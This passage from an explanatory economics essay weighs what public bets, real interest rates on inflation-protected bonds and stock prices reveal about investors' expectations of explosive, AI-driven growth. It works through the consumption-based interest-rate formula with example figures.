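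At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. That would be a fair estimate of the probability that separates the two sides if a dollar were worth the same to them whoever won, but the fast-growth side wins only in a world where people are richer. If the winners are 30 percent richer by then and value an extra dollar proportionately less, they would need a chance of about 25 percent to break even. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, and a donation to it could be more or less valuable in such a world.

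Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, have bet on whether world output will rise more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. If it does, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan pays Barnett whatever $2,000 of American shares bought in July 2023 is then worth. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 of the same shares. Caplan wanted the stakes in shares because he thought $2,000 in cash would be trivial in a world that had grown that fast.

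Both bets have a break-even probability near 20 percent, but a handful of people chose those round odds, so they are not a market price. The bets show only that some informed people disagree enough to risk money. Neither bet could settle whether growth will stay fast. One year of 15 percent growth could be part of a level effect, a one-time rise in output that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. If the Moll side wins in 2034, explosive growth could still come in 2040.

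### What interest rates imply about growth

Bond markets involve far more money than private bets. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using these markets to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, an idea they later developed in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. They may also want to borrow so they can spend some of that wealth now. With less saving and more borrowing, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

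Suppose someone expects to be twice as rich in ten years and will then value an extra dollar half as much. Giving up a dollar today is worthwhile only if it returns at least two dollars after inflation. That requires a real return of 7.2 percent a year, even if the person is perfectly patient. The general rule is

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. In the example, ρ is zero and γ is one. The table uses a ρ of 1 percent a year.

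| Expected growth per person | Real interest rate if γ = 1 | Real interest rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 15% | 16% | 31% |

Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings save less. A 1 percent yearly chance of everyone dying adds about one percentage point. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither an AI boom nor an AI catastrophe, but it would be unclear from high rates which one they expected.

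At the start of 2026, American inflation-protected government bonds paid about 1.9 percent a year above inflation over ten years and about 2.6 percent over thirty. Together, these yields imply a rate of roughly 3 percent from 2036 to 2056. With γ at one and impatience at 1 percent, that corresponds to growth per person of 2 percent a year, the rate of the past 150 years. Investors as a group clearly did not expect growth of 15 percent.

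Investors could still have thought rapid growth possible. When growth is uncertain, a safe bond is most valuable in the futures where people are poorest, so those futures largely determine its price. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that growth will average 15 percent for thirty years and an 80 percent chance that it will stay at 2 percent. With γ at one, the thirty-year rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points. Even a 20 percent chance of infinite wealth would add less than 0.75 points, because the bond would be worthless to its owner only in that 20 percent of cases. A 50 percent chance of 15 percent growth would add about 2.2 points.

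The thirty-year rate was about 1.5 percent in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues first published their argument, and had risen by about one percentage point by early 2026. If AI explained the whole increase, investors could have raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from zero to more than a quarter. But government borrowing and central banks' bond sales also push rates up, and probably explain much of the rise. The interest-rate test can rule out a consensus among investors that explosive growth is coming, but it can't distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 20 percent one.

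Price movements on particular days avoid some of these problems. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bonds around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, that means investors came to expect less growth or to see extreme outcomes as less likely. The releases may have disappointed people who had expected more, but the sample is small and other news also affected bonds in those weeks.

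Investors may also be wrong, since they are good at pricing next year's profits but have little experience pricing unprecedented events. Or they may be slow to act on what they believe. Someone who is sure that rates will rise can bet against long-term bonds. If the thirty-year rate went from 2.6 to 5.6 percent, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would fall by nearly 60 percent. But the bet pays off early only if other investors change their minds, and until then it can lose money.

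The equation also treats everyone as one person who shares in the growth. A worker who expects AI to take her job may save more, not less, even if she expects GDP to soar. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, so saving by worried workers could hold interest rates down. However, wealthy people own most financial assets and would have good reason to spend more. That spending and heavy demand for money to build data centres and factories would push rates up.

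Finally, γ may be lower than usual in a world transformed by AI. If new technology offered decades of extra healthy life, a dollar might remain valuable even to the very rich. With γ at 0.5, growth of 15 percent would raise the real rate to 8.5 percent instead of 16. Even 8.5 percent is more than three times the rate on thirty-year bonds.

### Why high share prices are weaker evidence

Optimists can point to the stock market instead, where investors have put enormous values on AI companies. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, depending on the definition, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). But faster growth has two opposite effects on share prices. It raises future profits, and it raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the standard formula is

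share price / yearly dividend = 1 / (r − g)

If impatience is 1 percent and γ is one, the effects cancel, and shares cost 100 times their dividends whatever the growth rate. If γ is two, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent lowers the price-dividend ratio from 33 to 9. An economy-wide boom could therefore make existing shares cheaper relative to their dividends.

AI companies' share prices can also rise sharply without the world economy growing much faster. Suppose investors expect these companies to earn an extra $500 billion a year in profit and value that profit at 25 times its annual amount. The companies would gain $12.5 trillion in value, but the extra profit would equal only about 0.4 percent of world output, and some of it may come out of rivals' profits or workers' wages.

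Economists surveyed for the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School in late November 2026 expected growth to continue and most often dated the next recession to 2029 or later, Econbrowser reports. They named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of a recession. The largest technology companies were then planning to raise investment by another $500 billion.
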